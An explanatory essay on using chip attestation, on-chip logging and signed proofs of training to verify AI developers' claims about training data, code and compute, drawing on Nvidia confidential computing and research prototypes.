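# Hardware attestation and on-chip logging as evidence of how an AI model was trained

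## What has to be shown, and to whom

In hardware attestation, a computer chip issues a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. With on-chip logging, the chip would also keep a record of what it ran. Together they could serve as evidence of how an AI model was trained. Today, when a developer says what data, code and amount of computing it used to train a model, and that it carried out no other large run, outsiders mostly have to take its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, reports that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they are useful for ordinary cybersecurity. Many of the other necessary pieces have yet to be built or stress-tested.

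### A training run, with numbers

The AI models in question are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers (the weights, or parameters) and a fixed procedure for using them to compute an output from an input. The weights start out random. Training data is processed in batches, and for a language model the data is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each batch, the developer's program computes how badly the model predicts the data and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large run makes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that the run can resume after a crash. The last checkpoint is either the finished model or the starting point for another round of training.

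AI models are trained on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large network has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory. As Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, developers therefore split the weights into shards and put one on each chip. The chips compute every update together, communicating over fast links, so at any moment each accelerator holds only a small, up-to-date piece of the model.

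Take an invented developer that owns 100,000 accelerators. It declares one training run of 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) on 4,096 of them. Shavit puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, at about 10^15 operations a second. No real job keeps a chip at its peak, so let each one manage 4×10^14. Then:

- 4,096 × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.64×10^18 operations a second for the whole group
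- 10^25 ÷ 1.64×10^18 ≈ 6.1 million seconds, or about 71 days

The same total can be estimated from the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. A standard rule of thumb is that operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter for the model's prediction and roughly four more to compute the corrections. The developer's model has 200 billion parameters, so 10^25 operations correspond to about 8.3 trillion tokens. An outsider who knows the number of chips, their speed and the days of training can check the total they give against the total from parameters and tokens. A developer who lies about one of these figures has to adjust another to match.

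### What the finished weights give away

At two bytes per weight, the finished model is a 400-gigabyte file. Someone who receives the file can run the model and score it on tests, but cannot tell from the file which data or code produced it. Statistical tests can be used to guess whether a particular text was in the training data, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) still lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

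A model's weights reveal a little about how it was trained. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 paper from Unemployment Labs, uses them to identify the training hardware. A model's random starting values come from a number generator, and the software spreads the work of generating them over the chip's cores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have 148 of these cores and its GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on the two pairs. Traces of the arrangement survive training. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that reproduced the traces. It found matches of 49 to 1,385 standard deviations for six Chinese models, where the best chance match should reach about 8. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers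 had disclosed their hardware.

This is good forensic work, but it leaves most of the developer's claim unverified. The pattern identifies the kind of chip on which the model started. Unemployment Labs acknowledge that they only infer that the same kind of chip carried out the training. The pattern doesn't show what data was used or where the chips were. The group also estimated the size of each run with the formula above. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, this gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed 2,048. But for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro the range is 750 to 6,000, and any estimate of this kind needs the number of training tokens, which the weights do not contain. So for a developer to prove more than this, somebody has to collect the evidence during the run.

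### Who wants the evidence, and what the law requires

A developer may need to show that it followed copyright or data-protection rules, and a cloud company may want to show that no customer used its machines for a large unreported training run. The need for evidence became more pressing in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower training of new models. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. He argues that nearly any slowdown short of switching off the chips fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

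Others want to stop large training runs altogether. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* is an interview with two of the researchers who proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips unsuited to training. Under such a pause, it might be enough to check that the monitored chips run permitted models and do no training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, contrasts this with verifying the training itself, for example by checking that it stays under a cap on operations. Lui considers verifying training technically harder, but it would let some training continue.

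The idea of using hardware as evidence is older than this debate. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could hold AI companies to the ethical principles they published. They wanted companies to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence could show to be likely or unlikely. Secure hardware was one of many measures they proposed, along with auditors, bounties and incident reports. At the time, protected areas for sensitive work were available on ordinary commercial chips but rarely on specialised accelerators, so they recommended that industry and academia develop such features for accelerators too. They also asked at least one laboratory to account in great detail for the computing used in a single project. In discussing hardware, they were mainly concerned with privacy and the theft of models.

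Shavit applied the idea to enforcing rules on training. He compared the task to nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors have to establish which. Accelerators pose the same difficulty because training a harmful model takes the same machines as training a useful one, and differs at most in code and data. He proposed that chips occasionally log traces of the weights they hold, that developers keep records explaining those traces, and that governments track who owns the chips. He called this a high-level design with open problems, and much of the later literature consists of attempts to solve them.

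So far, the law requires only documents. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data and computation and to publish a summary of the training content. It presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, the size of the invented developer's run. California's SB 53, as enacted, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must publish safety documents, and the state's AB 2013 requires a public summary of training datasets. None of the three laws requires developers to support their figures with signed evidence from the chips.

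### The vocabulary of signed evidence

Six terms recur in everything that follows, and each has a counterpart in daily life.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it quickly from the file, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. People who download an operating system often compare the hash of their copy with the one on the maker's website to check that the file didn't change during download. A **digital signature** also shows who vouches for the file. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. For example, a phone installs a system update only if the manufacturer's signature on it is valid.

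A chip's **root of trust** is the secret key and circuitry on which the credibility of all its signed statements depends. The chip in a bank card, for example, contains a key that is not supposed to leave the card, and a shop's terminal accepts the card because it has that key. A thief who extracted the key could make a second card that the terminal would also accept. Similarly, someone who extracted an accelerator's key could forge its signed statements, which is why much of the difficulty with this evidence concerns who can get at the key.

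A **trusted execution environment** (TEE), which Brundage and colleagues also call a "secure enclave", is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. They give the example of an iPhone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, using data kept in a physically separate part of the device. A model developer can similarly use a TEE to process secret weights or data on a machine whose administrator should not see them.

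A **measurement** is a hash that a device records of the firmware, software or settings loaded on it. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Many office laptops take measurements each time they start up. If the start-up software has changed, the encrypted disk stays locked until the owner types in a long recovery code. An **attestation** is a device's signed statement of its identity and measurements, which a remote party can check. Some banking apps use attestations to block phones with modified operating systems. The phone signs a statement about its own state, and the app refuses to open if the bank's server rejects that statement.

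For an accelerator, the statement would be something like "genuine chip, this model, this firmware". That is useful, but it covers only the machine and its software, and the machine can then process anything. Reuel and colleagues say a TEE could also sign for the exact program it ran, or return a hash of the inputs and outputs so that the developer can keep the data itself private. They add that existing hardware lacks the firmware to do this, that the firmware may need to be unusually secure, and that the overhead could be prohibitive at the largest scales.

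### Prover, Verifier and three kinds of cheat

Two terms in this literature come from computer security. The **Prover** is the party that trained the model and makes the claim, and it usually owns the chips. The **Verifier** is the party that must decide whether to believe the claim, who may be a regulator, a customer, an auditor or a foreign government. Shavit considers two settings. In domestic oversight, the Verifier is the Prover's own government, which can demand records, as it already does for financial transactions, and can fine or prosecute. Between countries, the Verifier has no such authority and depends on what the Prover has agreed to. The precedent is arms control, where Russia let American inspectors look at its missiles because it got the same assurance in return.

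Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the task much easier, because the evidence only has to make exposure likely enough to deter the Prover, not make cheating impossible. Refusing to cooperate also counts against the Prover, as it would in a financial audit. I wouldn't go so far as to doubt the assumption, but it is weaker in a race.

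The assumption that a Prover will fear exposure is weaker in a race. A Prover has less reason to fear exposure if it expects to have the model it wanted before it is exposed.

The value of evidence depends on who might be faking it, and three grades of adversary cover most cases. The mildest is a careless company that mistakenly trains on a dataset it had promised to leave out, or forgets to count a run it restarted. It isn't trying to tamper with the evidence, so even simple automatic records improve on memory and spreadsheets.

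A company willing to cheat writes its own training software, administers its own machines and chooses what to hand over, so any record its staff can edit is weak evidence. It also has the chips in its own building and could tamper with them as far as its skill and budget allow. But it risks penalties, and its employees may talk.

The most capable adversary is a state with physical control of the chips, laboratories, professional hackers and power over the companies on its territory. Shavit considers a government that makes several firms each contribute a small part of their chips to one secret run, and a chipmaker that colludes with the Prover to put a back door in the firmware. He also reports that hardware specialists generally believe unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's attestation, so his scheme includes physical inspections. Baker and colleagues assess the chip-based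 methods against determined states, and expect that such states could get around them until research has made substantial progress.

### Origin, quantity and absence

The developer's statement contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim of **origin** is that this model came from this data and this code. To check it, the Verifier needs a hash that commits the developer to specific data, a record of the code that the machines loaded, and something that ties both to the final weights. A clean dataset is not enough because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, the developer may show an auditor one dataset and train on another.

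A matching hash shows only that the data are the same. Suppose the developer hands over the hash of its 8.3-trillion-token dataset in January and opens the dataset to an auditor in June. If the hashes match, the data have not changed in between. The dataset may still contain pirated novels or working computer exploits, which nobody could detect from the hash. To find out whether the data are acceptable, a person or an agreed program has to examine them, and the developer will want that done somewhere the data cannot leak.

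Small additions to the training data are also hard to rule out. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule may take very little computing. In the example, the 4,096 accelerators process a thousandth of the data, or 8.3 billion tokens, in about 100 minutes.

The claim of **quantity** is that the run used a stated amount of computing. It requires evidence of which accelerators took part, for how long, and what work they did. Brundage and colleagues mention three complications in counting: number formats of different precision, mixtures of different chips, and models that start from the weights of earlier ones. If the 200-billion-parameter model started from someone else's finished model, the 10^25 operations cover only the last part of its training.

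The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the Prover would gain by overstating or understating its computation. Signed records from 4,096 machines help a developer in a dispute over a stolen model show that it really did the computation. A developer under a legal cap wants the figure to look small, and the same records are weak evidence that it complied. They establish only a minimum, and further work on the same model may have taken place elsewhere in the building.

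The next claim is **absence**, meaning that no other large run took place. The invented developer has 95,904 accelerators outside the declared run. At the same speed, they could repeat that run in about three days, and over the 71 days they could perform about 2.3×10^26 operations, 23 times the declared total. Even a perfect record of the declared run would not show what those chips did, so the Verifier needs an inventory of the developer's chips and an account of what all of them were doing, including the ones that served customers or ran climate simulations.

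Baker and colleagues divide this work into accounting fully for the known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. They add that a sensible cheat will attack wherever detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching it is about the same as the chance that the weakest check catches it. Even excellent proof of origin is therefore of little use against a developer with a secret second cluster.

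Showing that no large training run took place also requires a definition of "large". Baker and colleagues define it as the amount of computing that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, however long the run actually takes, so a three-day run on 95,904 accelerators would count. Much smaller runs cannot be ruled out. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, supporters of a training pause concede that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but say that a run well beyond today's leading models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

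## Showing that the chips are genuine and in a known state

A log from an accelerator is little use if the accelerator is a fake or its owner has altered its firmware, so the Verifier has to rule out both before it looks at anything else. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already supply signed evidence on both points when they run in confidential computing mode. In this mode, a GPU works with a CPU's TEE and encrypts the data the two exchange. Nvidia introduced the mode with its Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (B200 and B300).

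Nvidia designed this attestation procedure for customers such as a hospital that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre and does not want the owner to read its patients' records. The customer checks the machines to guard against their owner. A developer making a claim about training is usually both customer and owner, so it writes the software inside the protected machine and also controls physical access to it. Much of the procedure still works, but some steps that protect the hospital do not help an outside Verifier.

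Nvidia publishes overviews of the mode but keeps many details to itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver (the software through which a processor controls the GPU) to record what passed between the processor and the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. Some gaps remain. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that one security processor on the chip performs the attestation, but the company's patents describe a different one doing it. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. Still, a Verifier has to accept a fair amount on the manufacturer's word.

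### How the GPU produces its report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip, and no software on the machine can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The secret key and the circuitry around it are the GPU's root of trust.

When the GPU starts, it goes through secure boot. Code permanently built into the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. So although a Prover can write its own firmware to the board, the chip will not run it.

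Secure boot doesn't show an outsider which firmware is running. It might be a version that Nvidia signed years ago and that attackers have since learned to exploit. So the GPU also measures its firmware and settings, and its report has 64 records for these measurements.

The chip signs the report with a separate attestation key, not the key in its fuses. It derives the attestation key from the fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it. If the firmware behind those measurements changes, the attestation key changes too, and the old certificate no longer matches.

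The Verifier's request for a report includes a fresh random number, which the GPU signs together with the measurements. Without this number, the Prover could save a good report, load different firmware, and send the old report again. In Nvidia's usual arrangement, the checking software runs inside the customer's protected machine and picks the number there. This suits the hospital, but an outside Verifier should choose the number and check the signed report itself.

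### How the Verifier checks it

Gu and colleagues traced the checks that Nvidia's own software makes. In order, and with the random number added, they are:

1. **Collect the certificates.** There are five. Two come from the GPU (for the attestation key and the device key) and three from the driver (for the Nvidia department that issues device certificates, for the GPU model, and for Nvidia's root authority). The Verifier throws away the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a doctored driver could supply a false root with a false chain to match. It then checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above.
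2. **Check for revocation.** The Verifier asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.
3. **Check the report's signature.** The Verifier uses the public attestation key for this and confirms that the signed random number is the one it sent.
4. **Fetch the reference values.** The report identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The Verifier downloads Nvidia's lists of approved measurements for those versions and checks the signatures on the lists, again with its own copy of the root certificate.
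5. **Compare.** Every measurement has to match an approved value. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Nvidia also offers this check as an online service. A Verifier who uses it relies on Nvidia for the verdict as well as the keys. A Verifier who runs the comparison locally doesn't rely on Nvidia for the verdict, but still gets the certificates, reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia.

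Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU runs programs only after a successful attestation. According to Nvidia's more exact release notes (2025), the driver accepts work once the attestation software sets a "ready" flag or the user sets it by hand. A hospital has no reason to deceive itself by setting the flag before the GPU passes attestation, but a developer under suspicion might do so. The Verifier therefore cannot treat a GPU running programs in this mode as evidence that it passed.

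### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

The GPU can use this mode only when attached to a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that is a complete software-defined computer with encrypted memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU issues its own attestation, which includes a signature that can be traced to Intel or AMD and a measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine was launched.

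The Verifier needs this other report because the driver and the training program run on the processor, and all data and instructions for the GPU pass through it. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Nvidia's 2026 technical blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both reports together before the customer releases any secrets, such as a model's decryption key, to the machine.

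A dishonest Prover could combine a valid processor report from a clean demonstration server with valid GPU reports from a different machine. To prevent this, the Verifier can require known software inside the virtual machine to collect the GPU reports over the encrypted session that the driver sets up with each GPU, then hash them together with the Verifier's random number. TDX and SEV-SNP reports both have a field for data supplied by software. If the software puts the hash there, the processor's signature also covers the GPU reports and the random number.

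This link is only as trustworthy as the software that collects the reports. The Prover administers the virtual machine and could load a program that forwards reports from anywhere. The Verifier therefore has to know from the processor's measurement exactly which software collected the reports, and someone has to have examined that software.

### What a valid report covers

A valid GPU report shows that the chip holds a key Nvidia issued to a particular GPU, that its firmware matches versions Nvidia approves, and that its settings are the approved ones. For example, a GPU started in developer mode, which leaves its internal performance counters readable, will fail attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes.

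The measurements in the attestation report don't cover the training program or the routines and data it sends to the GPU after the firmware has started. The report also omits the number of operations performed, the hours the chip was busy, the weights in its memory and the location of the machine.

Suppose a developer has two identical servers. One trains a model on licensed text and the other on pirated novels. Their GPU reports differ only in the chips' identities, the random numbers and the signatures. The same would be true of a third identical server that was answering customers' questions or standing idle. A valid GPU report alone is therefore no evidence of which training ran, or whether any did.

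An attestation report also describes only one moment. Nvidia's blog post says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, while the declared run lasts 71 days. Nvidia recommends regular attestation. More frequent reports would help the Verifier notice if a chip had been reset into different firmware or had disappeared, but not if the dataset had changed.

The mode makes outside checking harder in one respect. To protect the customer, it turns off the performance counters and limits the machine's maintenance controller to little more than health readings. Gu and colleagues scanned the entire 16-megabyte range of addresses at which the host can normally read the H100's control registers. They found that 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value with the mode off, and 0.02% with it on. This is good for the hospital, but a cloud company that wants to show that no customer carried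 out a large unreported run can see less of what its customers are doing, and would need their cooperation to learn more.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The generations differ in how much they encrypt and how many GPUs one protected machine can contain. Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and its NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that work as a unit.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
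|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Not encrypted; access blocked from outside | No encryption documented | "Protected"; Nvidia does not specify encryption |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| GPUs in one protected machine | 1 or 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |

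Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) state in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights and data stay encrypted in the B200's memory, but they tested speed and took the security for granted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be unencrypted in a GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. Nvidia's documents fit Gu and colleagues' account better. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU, and the release notes mention encrypted traffic between a GPU and its memory for only one model, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package.

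On the H100 and B200, the memory is inside the package, next to the processor die. It is safest to assume that its contents are unencrypted and that a hardware barrier stops the rest of the machine from reaching them. To get past the barrier, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia says the mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks of this kind.

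The links between GPUs are more exposed because they run across the circuit board and through separate switch chips. On Hopper, someone with access to the switches might read or alter the traffic. Reading alone would be a serious problem for the hospital, but a Verifier would worry more about alteration, because a Prover could feed a GPU numbers that the attested program never produced. Blackwell has dedicated circuits to encrypt this traffic.

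The mode is useful for large training runs only if it supports several GPUs per machine. The invented developer's finished model takes up 400 gigabytes, and a B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a protected machine with one GPU could not hold the weights. Until recently, Blackwell was limited to one GPU per protected machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur described machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month still listed support for only one. A user later confirmed in a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver, and Nvidia's 2026 blog post lists both the B200 and the B300 as supporting eight.

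Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single security domain for the Vera Rubin rack, covering its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. The page compares the rack's speed with that of unencrypted operation, which implies that the links are encrypted. It is marketing material and too general for a Verifier to learn what the rack's report would contain.

Nvidia's certificates and reference values don't apply to accelerators made by AMD, Google or Chinese companies such as Huawei. For a mixed fleet, the Verifier needs a device key, approved measurements and a revocation service from each manufacturer. In the procedure above, AMD supplies the processor, with SEV-SNP. Its extension SEV-TIO, like Intel's TDX Connect, is meant to let a virtual machine admit any device that can attest to its state through shared industry standards. Another company's accelerator could in principle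 join in the same way as Nvidia's. Gu and colleagues also cite research designs for other types of AI chip, where the researchers were freer to change the hardware. Google's TPUs present an additional difficulty, because if Google trained the model, the Prover would also be the manufacturer that vouches for the chips.

### Attesting 4,096 accelerators

The declared run used 4,096 accelerators of roughly H100 speed. In machines of eight:

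- 4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 protected machines
- 4,096 GPU reports + 512 processor reports = 4,608 reports
- 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 records in the GPU reports

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, each machine also has four switches. According to Nvidia's announcement of the mode, attestation now covers the switches too. If each switch supplies its own report, that adds 2,048 reports, for a total of 6,656. The same number of GPUs would fill 57 Vera Rubin racks.

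An ordinary server can easily check signatures and hashes on this scale. Even hourly reports from every GPU would total about 7 million over the 71 days. Because each chip has its own certificate, the Verifier can also confirm that 4,096 reports came from 4,096 different chips rather than from a few chips reporting repeatedly. This gives some support to the claim of quantity, since it shows that the developer had at least that many genuine accelerators switched on.

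Each time a machine restarts, the Verifier needs new reports from it, joined to the old ones in a record of which chips took part and when. Hardware failures routinely force restarts in a run of this size, and every replacement GPU has a new identity. The security design also requires some restarts. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, at least as of August 2025, the software could not renew its encryption keys during operation, so Nvidia told users in its release notes to shut down the virtual machine and launch it again to get new ones.

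The 4,608 reports don't show whether the 512 machines were working on the same job or on 512 small ones. The protected domain ends at the edge of each machine, so it doesn't cover the network between them, which a large training run depends on.

### The cost in speed

A developer will resist a security mode that makes training much slower. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, published the most detailed speed measurements for Blackwell in June 2026. They ran each job twice on one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, using the same disks, once with the security mode on and once with it off.

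Most of their tests concern inference, the use of a finished model. With well-configured software the loss was about 1 to 3%, but with some unmodified software it was 30 to 40%. Nvidia's blog post, which advertises up to 98% of normal speed, covers only inference. On eight B300s serving a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests.

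For training, Asad and Grunseid give three results. The times appear to be for one update of the weights:

| Model and number format | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

(In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights.)

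Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Calculations inside each chip ran at the usual speed, but during training the chips have to combine their partial results many times per update, and encryption slows every exchange. In a separate test on four B200s, the standard operation for adding up numbers across chips slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a drop of 16%, although they round this to 10% in their table. A short message from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

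The 24% figure is somewhat doubtful. Developers use 8-bit numbers to speed up training, but in this test the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so the set-up was probably not well tuned for it. The training figures also don't come from repeated runs, as those for the main inference test do. I think 10 to 13% is a reasonable estimate for one eight-GPU Blackwell server.

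If the whole declared run slowed down by that much, it would take 78 to 80 days instead of 71, which would be bearable. But nobody can assume the slowdown would be the same, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines or the time that attestation and start-up take.

The network card in a training cluster normally reads and writes the GPU's memory directly, using a technique Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential computing mode blocks this, so data going to a GPU in another machine has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Each GPU's encrypted channel to the CPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while a common 400-gigabit network card moves 50. Adding CPU cores does not help, because the current software uses a single core per GPU for the encryption.

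A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the invented developer. Suppose it splits the 200 billion weights over 64 chips and trains 64 such copies in parallel, with 16 million tokens per update:

- One update takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 1.6×10^7 ≈ 1.9×10^19 operations, or about 12 seconds on the whole cluster.
- Each chip holds about 3.1 billion weights. At two bytes each, the corrections for them come to 6.25 gigabytes.
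- Adding up the corrections across the 64 copies by the usual method means that each chip sends, and receives, about twice that amount, 12.5 gigabytes.
- At 10 gigabytes a second this takes 1.25 seconds if the two directions run at once, or 2.5 seconds if they have to take turns. At 50 gigabytes a second it takes a quarter of a second.

So this exchange alone could take between a tenth and a fifth of each update's time, on top of the losses inside each server. Good software reduces some of the waiting by running calculations during transfers, but the mode makes that harder because it forces many transfers to finish before other work can continue. The estimate may also be too low, because Asad and Grunseid recorded only 3.5 gigabytes a second from processor to GPU in another of their tests.

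The planned remedy is a set of standards that let a processor and a device set up an encrypted connection in hardware, so that data need not pass through a shared buffer. If both the GPU and the network card supported these standards, direct transfers could resume inside the protected domain. Gu and colleagues report that the Linux kernel gained the first parts of this support in February 2026, with more to follow. No one has yet measured a run on hundreds of attested machines, so the overhead of attesting a run like the declared one is a guess.

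### Recognising a GPU by its timing

All of this requires a chip with Nvidia's confidential computing mode and trust in Nvidia's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a weaker check that needs neither. A small program measures how many clock cycles each of the GPU's cores takes to read from different parts of memory. The distances on the chip are fixed, so the map of these timings works as a fingerprint. On an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the map hardly changed during six hours at full load.

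The timings also reveal the type of chip. The B200 consists of two dies, and the program found that the chip's 148 cores split into two groups of 74 and that reading from the other die took about 30 extra cycles. An older V100 showed no such split. To check the B200's location, Alpay and Alpay measured how long signals took to reach the machine from 169 points on the internet. After discarding one faulty reading, they placed it within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

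The tests used only five rented GPUs. The program told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products with different numbers of cores. Alpay and Alpay leave the question of whether it can tell two B200s apart to earlier research on other chips. A Verifier would need this ability to notice if one B200 were swapped for another.

It also matters who runs the program. Alpay and Alpay assume it is run by a customer who suspects a cloud provider. Their certificate is a set of hashes with no signature from the chip, so a Prover who owns the machine could invent the timings and hash those. If the Verifier or attested software runs the program, the timings can add to a signed report an approximate location and a check on the type of chip that doesn't depend on Nvidia's key. Someone who had stolen a B200's key and used it on other hardware would also have to imitate the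 B200's timing. It is not known whether the program works in confidential computing mode, which restricts some of the GPU's timers.

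## Tying data, code and weights to the attested machines

The Verifier cannot tell from attestation reports whether a server trains on licensed text or pirated novels unless the software inside the TEE adds information about the job. That software can fill a data field in the processor's report, the same field proposed above for a hash of the GPU reports. If it also does the training, it can put hashes of the dataset and the finished weights there too. The processor then signs those hashes together with its measurement of the software that supplied them.

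### A signed proof of training

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a working version of this. They started from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results, which readers have to take on trust. Their system, Laminator, runs a job inside a TEE and signs for what went in and what came out. For training, the signed statement is:

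Sign("PoT", h(M), h(A), h(D), h(T)), where M = Train(D, A, T)

- h is an ordinary hash function, so the statement contains four short fingerprints and none of the files.
- D is the training dataset.
- A is the architecture, a file that lists the number and types of the network's layers.
- T is the file of training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights and the number of passes through the data.
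- M is the finished model. A customer who receives the weights can hash them and see whether they match.
- "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The label stops the Prover from passing off a signature on some other job, such as an accuracy test, as this one.
- Sign is a signature with a key that only the TEE's attestation mechanism can use. It also covers the measurement of the software in the TEE.

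The measurement of the program matters most, as it does for software that collects GPU reports. Without it, an unknown program could have hashed the licensed text and trained on the novels. If someone has read the measured program and confirmed that it trains on the same data it hashes, the statement describes the training run as well as the machine. Laminator's checking software therefore has a list of approved programs and the claims it accepts from each. The prototype hard-codes this list, but in real use an endorser whom the Verifier trusts would have to sign it.

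The statement also supports the claim of quantity. If the Prover lets an inspector read the hashed files, the inspector can get the parameter count from A, the number of tokens from D and the number of passes from T. For the hypothetical developer, the rule of thumb then gives 10^25 operations, which is still only a minimum.

Because the dataset appears as a hash, the Prover can link the proof of training to other signed statements about the same data. Laminator can compute the ratio of men to women in a dataset and sign the result alongside h(D). A developer could similarly use an agreed program to search the dataset for pirated novels, and show the Verifier the signed result without the data. Duddu and colleagues caution that attestation guarantees which computation ran but not that it was correct, so even a faulty search program would get a valid signature.

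The Laminator paper tests its system on six small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters, using an Intel processor and no GPU. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, on an 11-second job. They added about an eighth of a second to the longest job, which ran for 59 hours. These figures exclude any slowdown from running in a TEE.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that needs no trusted chip. They let the Prover convince anyone that it carried out a computation without revealing the inputs. But verifying a single training update this way takes about 15 minutes for VGG11, a small image network. A run like the declared one, at 16 million tokens per update, has about 519,000 updates, which would take nearly 15 years to verify even for VGG11.

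### Language models on processors and GPUs

Laminator keeps the entire job inside the processor's TEE, which rules out GPUs and large datasets. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, removed both restrictions. Their prototype uses a protected machine with Intel TDX and one H100 in confidential computing mode. It works as follows:

1. Someone requests a job, such as training, and supplies the inputs and a challenge value that will identify this request.
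2. The protected machine reads the inputs and hashes them.
3. It runs the job on the processor and GPU, obtains the GPU's own attestation, and hashes the outputs.
4. It puts the name of the job, the challenge and all the hashes into the data field of the processor's report.
5. The processor's attestation system signs the report.

A proof of training in PAL\*M has the same parts as Laminator's, plus the GPU's attestation and a hash of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Verifier may not be present during training. It could be a regulator who asks about the model a year later, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp. A Verifier involved from the start would do better to supply its own random number.

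PAL\*M also has an attestation for preprocessing, which includes hashes of the dataset before and after. An auditor reads text but the training program takes tokens as input, so if nothing links the two, the developer can show the auditor one dataset and train on the tokens of another.

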